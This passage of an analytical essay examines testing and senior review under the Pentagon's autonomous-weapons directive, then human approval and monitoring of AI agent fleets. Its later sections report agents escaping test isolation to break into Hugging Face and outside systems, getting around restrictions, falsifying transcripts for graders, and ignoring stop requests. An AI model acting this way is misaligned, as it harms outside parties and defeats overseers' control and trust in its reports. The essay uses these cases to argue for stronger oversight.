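Testers might get their 300 trials by flying the munition 30 times over each of ten sites. If its mistakes depend mostly on the site, the 30 flights over one site count as little more than one trial. In the worst case, the testers have only ten independent results, and ten results without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26 percent.

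New terrain causes a similar problem. Three hundred clean trials in a desert are weak evidence that a weapon will work in a wet forest. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing, so in principle they wouldn't launch it there. But it is hard to know which differences matter. Image-recognition software might work in snow but misidentify a type of tractor common in one province.

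An enemy can make a rare mistake common by learning what triggers it. Suppose the software mistakes any truck for a radar vehicle if metal sheets are arranged a certain way on its roof, and one launch in 200 would encounter that arrangement by chance. There is a 22 percent chance that 300 trials would never encounter it. An enemy who discovers the trick can put the sheets on every truck near a town, and the error rate from the trials then predicts almost nothing. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth about this kind of manipulation. The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries, which help if the testers think of the trick first.

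Software updates also make old results less useful. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as an example of something that can change how a weapon operates and so require new tests. If engineers retrain the software every three weeks, they produce about 17 versions a year, and running 300 new trials on each would take more than 5,000 trials. Testers could instead repeat a short fixed set of trials after each update. That would catch many new faults, but engineers who know the trials will tend to tune the software to pass them, perhaps without meaning to.

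Combat provides more evidence, as long as someone finds out what the weapon hit. Analysts also have to count errors per engagement rather than per sortie, as the Patriot's record in 2003 showed.

Testing is still a useful safeguard, because trials can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. An officer who approves strikes also has no proven error rate unless somebody measures it. But a weapon's test results justify dropping the officer's approval only if those citing them can say how many tests were run, under what conditions and with which version of the software.

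### The people who test

In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He cited an internal review that found redundant work and tasks the law didn't require. The proposed budget described earlier would cut the office by two-thirds.

The cut reduces the number of people outside the military services who can question a test plan, for example by asking why all ten sites are in the same desert. It doesn't directly reduce the number of trials, because the services' own test organizations run them. Losing outside reviewers matters more for weapons that engage targets without an operator's approval, since no operator is there to make up for a weak test.

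The department's testing rules were already dated, according to a December 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the auditors compared those rules with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, ask users for feedback throughout, and use "digital twins", or detailed computer models of a product. The Pentagon's rules for urgent purchases and software included some of these practices, but the rules for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely didn't.

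The department agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which was to build users' feedback into test plans, because its policy already requires programs to work with fleet operators. The GAO's auditors think that earlier and more frequent tests would speed up purchases, so the department may not have to choose between speed and evidence as often as its leaders suggest.

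In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." He may be right about some weapons, but nobody can weigh those risks without an estimate of how often a weapon goes wrong, and testers are responsible for producing that estimate.

### Ten AI projects

A second GAO study, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), covers the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidance, which is separate from the directive but has similar provisions, including on testing and monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project, out of 378 that the department had reported by February. The projects included automatic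 target recognition and AI agents.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) and KJZZ report these results:

- Nine of the ten organizations had created oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.
- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, six guidelines from 2021.
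- Three, as described earlier, didn't know about monitoring after deployment.

The six who identified risks are probably the least worrying, because a team that finds no risks in a military AI project may not have looked carefully. The four are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a stronger version of their answer, that none of a project's requirements matched the tenets. That would be alarming in a project near deployment, but several of the ten were at an early stage.

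The GAO's sample of ten projects out of 378 is too small for meaningful percentages, and the GAO doesn't claim that it represents the rest. The study is more useful for the obstacles it found. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the work on weapons presumably happens. The Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. If a weapon contained such a model, the service would struggle to meet the directive's requirement that relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology.

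The office responsible for the guidance had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the council where the services share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organizations said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

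The Pentagon agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by October 22, and officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganization. That reorganization also affects the senior review, because since August 2025 the chief AI officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The AI officer helps prepare the reviews and the under secretary is one of the approvers, so an AI officer who doubts a weapon may now have to disagree with their own superior.

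### The record of the senior review

In March 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, but it has been less clear since then. Brandi Vincent reports in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* that she asked repeatedly in 2023 whether the department had reviewed or approved any autonomous weapon. In September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", and later declined to add anything about systems that had gone through it or were still in it.

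In August 2023, an unnamed senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and that the department was applying the rigor of the new text, but he said the details were classified. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, confirmed only that people were always discussing different systems. So at least one weapon had probably entered the review by then, but there is no public sign of whether the officials approved it.

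Congress learns more than the public does. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defense authorization act for 2026, also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. That should let the defense committees notice a weapon with a thin legal review, if their members have the time and staff to read the reports closely.

The department has good reasons to hide what a particular weapon can do, but weaker reasons to hide how many weapons the officials have reviewed, refused, sent back for changes or exempted through waivers. An enemy could do little with those four numbers, but outsiders could use them to begin to see whether the review ever stops a weapon. A perfect approval rate would still be ambiguous, because the services might submit only weapons that are sure to pass.

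The department could get better evidence by testing its reviewers. It could send them the file of an older weapon with a known defect left in, such as the Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft before 2003, and see whether they catch it.

### Autonomous weapons that units use as semi-autonomous

Some weapons can choose their own targets and, according to Just Security, only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drone is the clearest example. The company markets it with an operator "on the loop", although its operators reportedly approve every target.

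Such a weapon loses its exemption from senior review if it has a mode *intended* for autonomous use. But a military service could argue that an unused autonomous capability isn't an intended mode, and write into its doctrine that operators must approve each target. If the enemy then jams the radio links, units will have a strong reason to switch the capability on. Combatant commanders are supposed to get specific approval first, but they would be asking in the middle of a war, when a waiver for urgent need is easiest to justify.

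The test record would also mislead them. Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without hitting a wrong target, but in 12 of them the operator rejected a wrong target that the software proposed. Without the operator, the drone would have had an error rate of 4 percent. Testers can easily find this out by recording what the software would have attacked, but they have little reason to do so if the paperwork describes the drone as semi-autonomous.

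Outsiders can seldom tell whether a unit used a weapon autonomously or under an operator's control. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person performs the strikes. It is safest to review a weapon that can work either way as autonomous, unless its makers have removed the capability or locked it so that a unit in the field can't turn it on.

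### Targets chosen by linked software

The directive can also miss cases where no single weapon chooses its target. CSIS wants American forces to have software that lets, for example, an Army surveillance drone direct a Navy loitering munition that is closer to the target. One program would detect a vehicle, a second would decide that it is worth attacking, and a third would assign the munition and send it the location.

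If nobody approves the target, the drone, software and munition together select and engage it without an operator. But someone who examined each part separately might not find an autonomous weapon. The surveillance drone is unarmed. The software doesn't fire anything, so it may fall under the exclusion for systems that aren't weapons. The munition attacks only the target it receives, as it would if a person had sent the location. The Army and the Navy might therefore each think they had no weapon to submit for review.

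Separate tests give weaker assurance too. If each of the three programs has passed 300 trials, each could still be wrong up to 1 percent of the time, so the chain could be wrong up to about 3 percent of the time. The error rate might be higher still, because the second program may have trained on carefully labeled images and now gets the first program's mistakes. Linking also creates more combinations than anyone can test, since ten kinds of sensor, five targeting programs and eight weapons can combine in 400 ways. The military is adding links quickly. In May 2026 the Army gathered contractors at Fort Carson, Colorado, to make their systems work together through open interfaces.

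This is still mostly a problem for the future. CSIS describes software that selects and engages targets without an operator as coming soon. In June, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the department's chief AI officer announced a network of AI agents for commanders but said it would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision." If a person actually chooses each target, the munition in the example is an ordinary semi-autonomous weapon.

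CSIS's proposal to treat such software as a weapon system is consistent with the directive's focus on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But CSIS also says the directive should then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is too broad, because it would include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower rule would require senior review of any combination of systems that can take a target from detection to attack without a person choosing the target, and would name one office to submit the combination for review.

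### The defenders' reply

A weapon that skips the senior review must still pass other reviews. When the Pentagon announced the 2023 directive, it stressed that the department requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before it approves any weapon (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). A drone that a service wrongly calls semi-autonomous, for example, would still need tests and a lawyer's approval.

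The reply answers the fear that nobody checks these weapons well, but it does less to address the two gaps, because the usual tests and legal reviews start from the service's description of the weapon. If the description says that an operator picks every target, testers and lawyers will assess the weapon on that basis. The file will also never reach the senior officials, who are the ones required to ask whether commanders and operators will have enough to decide.

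Defenders can also say that the senior review has a short record because few weapons qualify for it. This is plausible, at least up to 2019. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit the exemption for supervised defense, most guided missiles are semi-autonomous, and the directive doesn't cover cyber tools or mines. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. If, as the Pentagon says, its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own, that would also explain why there have been few reviews.

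But if few weapons have gone through the review, there is little evidence of how well it works. Supporters can cite its sensible list of questions, but no record of bad weapons being rejected. It would also be unfair to call the review a rubber stamp, since critics know of no bad weapon that passed it.

### What an approver adds to the tests

The same arithmetic shows that dropping operator approval would greatly increase the testing a weapon needs. Suppose a weapon has chosen targets in 300 clean trials, so up to 1 percent of its choices might be wrong. Testers then show an operator 50 planted false targets, and she rejects them all. By the 3/*n* rule, she probably misses no more than about 6 percent. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most six wrong engagements in 10,000 for the weapon and operator together, with about 90 percent confidence because both bounds have to hold. Testing the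 weapon alone would take nearly 4,000 clean trials to show the same thing with the same confidence.

This works only if the planted targets resemble the ones the weapon gets wrong. A truck that the software misidentifies may also fool the operator, especially if she sees the same blurred image for two seconds. She needs the time, independent information and freedom to refuse that the crews in the earlier cases often lacked. If she has them, a modest number of trials can support a strong claim about the weapon and the operator together.

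Trials are still necessary for an approved weapon, because operators have to know when to distrust it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that people can exercise judgment over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which they learn from development, testing and training. Commanders need the same knowledge to decide where to send a weapon that nobody will supervise.

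Tests and review can most reasonably replace approval for a weapon like the Phalanx, which leaves no time to ask anyone and whose crews can practice repeatedly against target drones. The radar-hunting munition would need far more trials, across many kinds of terrain and traffic, to justify the same trust. If jamming makes a radio link useless, the service can still limit launches to conditions it has tested heavily, such as one desert with little traffic. That would make the munition less useful, but the test results would apply to the launch.

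## Approving each action when one person supervises many software agents

Unlike a gun defending against six missiles, AI agents that write code, move data, buy things and send messages can usually stop and wait for a person to answer. Approving every action is mostly a nuisance with one agent, but with an agent fleet, in which one person or a small team runs many agents at once, it can take so many people that the agents hardly save any work.

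### How many machines one person can run

Researchers who study robot supervision use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can keep working:

machines per person = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a robot can work for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. While that robot works, its supervisor has time to help 20 others, so she can supervise 21 in total.

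That is the maximum, because it assumes that she never rests and that each robot needs her just as she finishes with the one before. In practice, requests bunch up. In a standard queueing model, where working times and interventions vary randomly around the same averages, three or four of the 21 robots are standing still at any moment, and each request waits about a minute and a half before she gets to it.

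The formula also leaves out the time people lose when they switch tasks. If she needs 30 seconds to work out what a robot was doing before she can spend 30 seconds helping it, each intervention takes a minute and the ceiling drops to 11. The loss is probably greater with software agents. It is easy to see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but the supervisor may need to know why an agent wrote a database command before she can judge it. Fan-out also measures only whether the machines keep working, not the quality of her decisions.

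### Two hundred agents

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which takes 40 consequential actions an hour, such as paying an invoice, changing a shared file or emailing a customer. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can handle 120 an hour, so the company needs 67 reviewers working without breaks to cover all 8,000. The fan-out formula gives the same result. An agent that acts every 90 seconds works alone for 60 seconds and waits 30 for approval, so one person can supervise (60 ÷ 30) + 1 = 3 agents, and 200 agents need 67 people.

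Now suppose that only irreversible actions need consent, and that these are 1 in 100. One reviewer could then do the job in 40 minutes of each hour, or the company could pay for more careful reviews:

| Actions that need consent | Requests an hour | Reviewers at 30 seconds each | Reviewers at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 67 | 400 |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 7 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 1 | 4 |

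The last row may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. But Claude made that estimate from single actions, without the rest of the session. The sample also includes trivial uses of tools, so the share among consequential actions is probably higher.

Some real fleets are much larger than 200. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 45 an hour per agent. If a person had spent 30 seconds reviewing each decision, Anthropic would have needed about 11,200 reviewers on duty at all times.

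Instead, software screens every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system checks the agents' work afterward, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and sends about 50 of them to people. In a 40-hour week, one employee could spend 48 minutes on each, which is long enough for real judgment. The low block rate offers limited reassurance because it doesn't include whatever the software missed.

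### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 percent. These rates are not proof that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless.

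Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary prompts. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped it. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier instead of the user judges whether an action is safe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

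Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and an engineer might look harder at a command that could delete her own database. But even if engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

The testers also stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would probably have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, which makes it less likely that the two together will catch nearly everything.

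Many users stop approving actions one by one as they gain experience. In data Anthropic published in February, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

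That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. A turn without approvals can contain many more actions, so interruptions per turn could rise while people check a smaller share of what the agent does. Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In 17 percent of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and delivery pressure, not from growing trust.

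Approval prompts often don't give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle people's files, finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. A typical prompt shows a command but not what the command will do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

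### Whether asking less can be safer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity *C*, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20 percent:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the floor after 65 requests. Turan used software to score 125 coding actions for risk and varied how risky an action had to look before the simulated reviewer saw it. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer saw 64 percent of the actions. Showing the reviewer even fewer raised the share that got through again, because the software itself let more dangerous actions pass.

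This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it can't show that they do. The 64 percent figure is also a poor target, because two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, far more than an ordinary fleet would produce. The model illustrates a narrower point, that a harmless request, even when answered correctly, uses up attention the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this, although boredom or habit, rather than fatigue, could also have caused it.

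Approvals did better in a study with human participants, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

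The people who used rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and about 15 points less than the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they often said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Approving each action did best, but those participants still stopped only about 60 percent of the overreach, compared with 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the difference in how common bad requests were probably matters a lot. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, and more than a third were bad. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad request among many harmless ones, which is closer to a fleet reviewer's position. Neither study measured what happens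 when the requests come from 200 different tasks.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that per-action oversight is hard to sustain, but it relies partly on reports from Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, so its support is not fully independent. For high-risk AI systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it, but it does not generally require them to approve each action.

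### The best reasons to keep approvals

Some mistakes are rare and impossible to undo. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehavior includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on shared code). In another example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

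The user in that case would probably have spotted the mistake at once because she knew which job she meant, whereas software has to infer it. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of agents overstepping, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Asking the user can therefore provide information that a better classifier may still lack. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers and employees depend on.

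This argument is strongest when the reviewer gave the agent its task. In the 200-agent company, the reviewer may never have spoken to the person who wanted the job canceled. When a request turns on what someone meant, it should go to that person where possible, even if that takes longer.

Approvals also show supervisors what their agents are doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. A purchasing agent might buy only from approved suppliers but order things nobody needs. A supervisor who sees its requests has a chance to notice.

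With 8,000 requests an hour, though, each reviewer sees a small and disconnected part of the work. Reviewing plans is probably a better way to stay informed. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans and have opinions about them, although many of the rejections may reflect a preference for another approach. A plan also explains what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't.

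The cost of 67 reviewers is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but it doesn't justify skipping approval for the few actions that could do lasting harm. A staff shortage is a reasonable excuse for not checking a file edit that anyone can reverse, though it is a poor excuse for a hasty bombing.

### Choosing which actions have to wait

Telling an agent to ask first isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It deleted messages from her real inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Separate software has to hold the action until a person answers. A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing, because agents usually try another route when someone denies a request. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and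 the classifier stopped it.

Software will also have to do most of the work of identifying irreversible actions, because people can't sort 8,000 actions an hour. Yan built a classifier that uses developers' descriptions of their tools to label them by consequence, such as deleting or spending. On 100 new tools, many of them deliberately difficult, its main label agreed with human judges 90 percent of the time. If it labels a tool that deletes records as harmless, a rule about deletions may never apply, and nobody will be asked to approve them. Yan's system sends cases to the user when the classifier's confidence is low, but this doesn't catch errors it makes with high confidence.

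Whether a command can be reversed depends on where it runs. Deleting a folder does little harm if it was backed up an hour ago, but without a backup the files may be lost for good, so the software has to check for one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would also help the reviewer decide where to spend her three minutes.

Some harm comes from several actions that look fine separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, one agent might copy customer records into a shared folder, and another might email the folder's contents to a supplier. The person reviewing the email needs to know where the attachment came from. Small purchases can also add up. If each of the 200 agents makes one $50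 purchase an hour, the fleet spends $240,000 in a day without making a large payment. A rule that applies only to single actions would miss both problems, so the company also needs limits on totals and on where data can go.

Reviewing even a short list of requests can become routine. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5 percent of dangerous commands, and a single reviewer who gets 80 an hour would reach 50 in less than 40 minutes. Eight reviewers would get ten each and could spend three minutes on every request with half the hour left free. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks, planting known errors to see whether they notice, and excluding reviewers who would benefit from an approval. If the eight reviewers still miss most of the planted errors, the company should take the most dangerous permissions away from the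 agents.

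## Applying the directive's stages to a fleet of software agents

The Pentagon's directive controls autonomous weapons mainly before they act, as a company does with its agents when it takes away their dangerous permissions. The directive's stages can therefore serve as a checklist for a civilian agent fleet, although the directive was written for weapons. It excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it wouldn't apply even if a fleet of the Pentagon's own agents broke into a company's servers.

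Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 show how limits set in advance can fail:

- In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes how agents in a test of hacking skills reached the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations.
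- OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, then restored it with closer monitoring.

All three involve AI developers testing their own models, and in two of them the models' task was to hack something. An ordinary company's invoice agents are much less likely to attack anyone, but the company probably has fewer people watching them.

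| The directive's stage | Counterpart for an agent fleet | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of time and area | Permissions, budgets, network access, credentials that expire | Tasks are often open-ended |
| Realistic testing | Trials with the real tools, rules and monitors | The test itself can harm outsiders |
| Senior approval before development and before fielding | Named people approve the plan, then the live access | Usually no public official takes part |
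| New review after substantial change | New review when the model, tools or task change | Changes may come every week, some of them from a supplier |
| Duty to stop or ask at the limit | The agent pauses and asks a named person | Waiting is usually cheap, but agents can also ask one another |
| Ability to deactivate | Halting the agents and canceling their credentials | Someone has to find every agent involved |
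| Monitoring after fielding | Logs, and software that reads them | There is far more to read, and agents may tamper with it |
| A commander who answers for use | A named owner of the fleet | The owner has no military training and no law of war to apply |

### Limits on what agents can reach

The radar-hunting munition has to stay within a 20-by-10-kilometer box for 30 minutes. The equivalent limits for an agent are the files, accounts and websites it can reach, the money it can spend, and the time before its credentials expire. Suppose the 200-agent company lets its agents pay only existing suppliers, up to $2,000 an invoice and $50,000 a day in total. If the bank enforces those limits, the agents can't pay out more than $50,000 a day, whatever they do. Testing can't guarantee such a cap, since even 300 trials without an error are consistent with a 1 percent error rate.

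A cap on spending works because amounts of money add up, but a cap on emails protects information less well, since an agent limited to one email a day could still send the whole customer list to the wrong person.

Open-ended tasks make it harder to set limits. The munition's engineers can list the signals and shapes that count as a target, but a manager who asks an agent to sort out billing complaints may not know which records it will need, so she will be tempted to grant broad access. It would be safer to start with very little access, have the agent request more, and let each new permission expire when the task ends.

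Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had limited the agents by giving them no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that blocking direct access was not enough when agents could reach other systems that had a connection. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

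OpenAI is now putting two layers of network control around its riskiest work. The second layer helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If each layer lets through one attempt in 100 and their faults are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If both depend on the same faulty service, that figure could rise to one in 100.

In Anthropic's case, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but nothing enforced that limit. The machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information it had to find. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope.

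That may be true of those tests, but OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that instructions alone are a weak limit. The company told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The instructions for the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, and the model got around its restrictions and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the idea and used it. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

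A munition's own software usually enforces its limits, which is reasonable because the munition doesn't look for ways around them. Agents sometimes do, so the bank, the network or another system they can't change should enforce theirs.

### Testing the whole arrangement

Weapon testers can fire over empty land or sea. A realistic test of hacking skills is harder to isolate, because the kinds of connections that make it realistic can also lead to other people's computers.

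Staff at both companies had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do in the tests. This was sensible, but it left the test environment's isolation as almost the only protection. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

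OpenAI reported this result itself, and a hundredfold drop may not be enough for a large fleet. If agents misbehaved in one task out of 50 without the safeguards and one in 5,000 with them, a fleet that did 10,000 tasks a day would still misbehave about twice a day. The experiment does show that testing a model without its safeguards is a poor guide to how the deployed system will behave. A company should therefore test its agents with the permissions, monitors and reviewers it will use in deployment, and test again before turning off any of these safeguards.

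The tests should include tasks that nobody can complete. In OpenAI's hacking test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be mentioned there as a solved one. Companies also hand out impossible tasks, usually by accident, as when they ask an agent to reconcile an account whose records are missing. The testers need to know whether the agent will report the gap or invent a way to fill it.

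Small trials will usually miss rare failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the problem in six of them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who ran 300 trials would have a 99 percent chance of missing it. But four of the six runs used the same scenario, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up and doesn't carry over to other fleets.

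Unlike munitions, agents can also interfere with the record of a test. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, because they expected an automated grader to read them. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be about different records. Either way, a company should keep its logs somewhere the agents can't write to.

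Even good tests will miss some things. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the long-running model's unwanted behavior. The company discovered it only because it had given the model to a limited group and monitored its use, and it then built new tests from those failures. A company can take the same approach by starting with five of its 200 agents for a month. An armed force can also begin with a few munitions, but if one goes wrong it may kill someone.

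### Who approves, and when

For the 200-agent company, the first of the directive's two approvals would correspond to deciding whether agents should do this work, and the second to deciding whether to give them live credentials. The manager who wants the fleet shouldn't make either decision alone. The head of security could check the access, a lawyer could check the contracts and data, and each could sign by name. In a small firm these people may share an office and a boss, which would make their reviews less independent than they appear.

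The timing of the second approval is harder to decide. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing catastrophic risks to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. The Department of Defense leaves a similar gap by allowing tests and experiments before the second approval. That gap is tolerable for a munition on an empty range, but an agent with a path to the internet can harm outsiders on its first day of testing. Someone should therefore approve the agent's access before the test begins, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

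In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases before training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

The directive gives its senior officials a list of things to verify. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe. For example, a developer might claim that agents in training can't harm anyone outside the company, and support this with narrower claims about the network, the monitors and the people who can stop the run, with test results for each. A reviewer could then ask what would happen if the service for installing software failed. A checklist entry marking network isolation as tested might never have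 led to that question.

A weakness of safety cases is that developers write them about their own products, and people building an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. Reviewers need time and a reason to attack the argument. They also have to decide what "acceptably safe" means, which may be no easier than deciding what level of human judgment is "appropriate". In August, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In a good safety case, the developer would state beforehand how much evidence is enough to restart the run.

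If OpenAI writes the case, somebody else should judge it. The company has an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to its leaders, and a committee of its foundation's board that oversees safety. The Pentagon's approvers are at least public officials, though they also work for the organization that wants the weapon. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Such rules could put a public official in the process, but only for powerful models. An ordinary company would probably still decide for itself whether to give an agent its payroll password.

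### When a change needs a new review

The directive's triggers for a new senior review translate fairly well to agents. The equivalents would be a new model, a new kind of task, access to new systems, a change in who is affected, and new ways for attackers to trick the agents.

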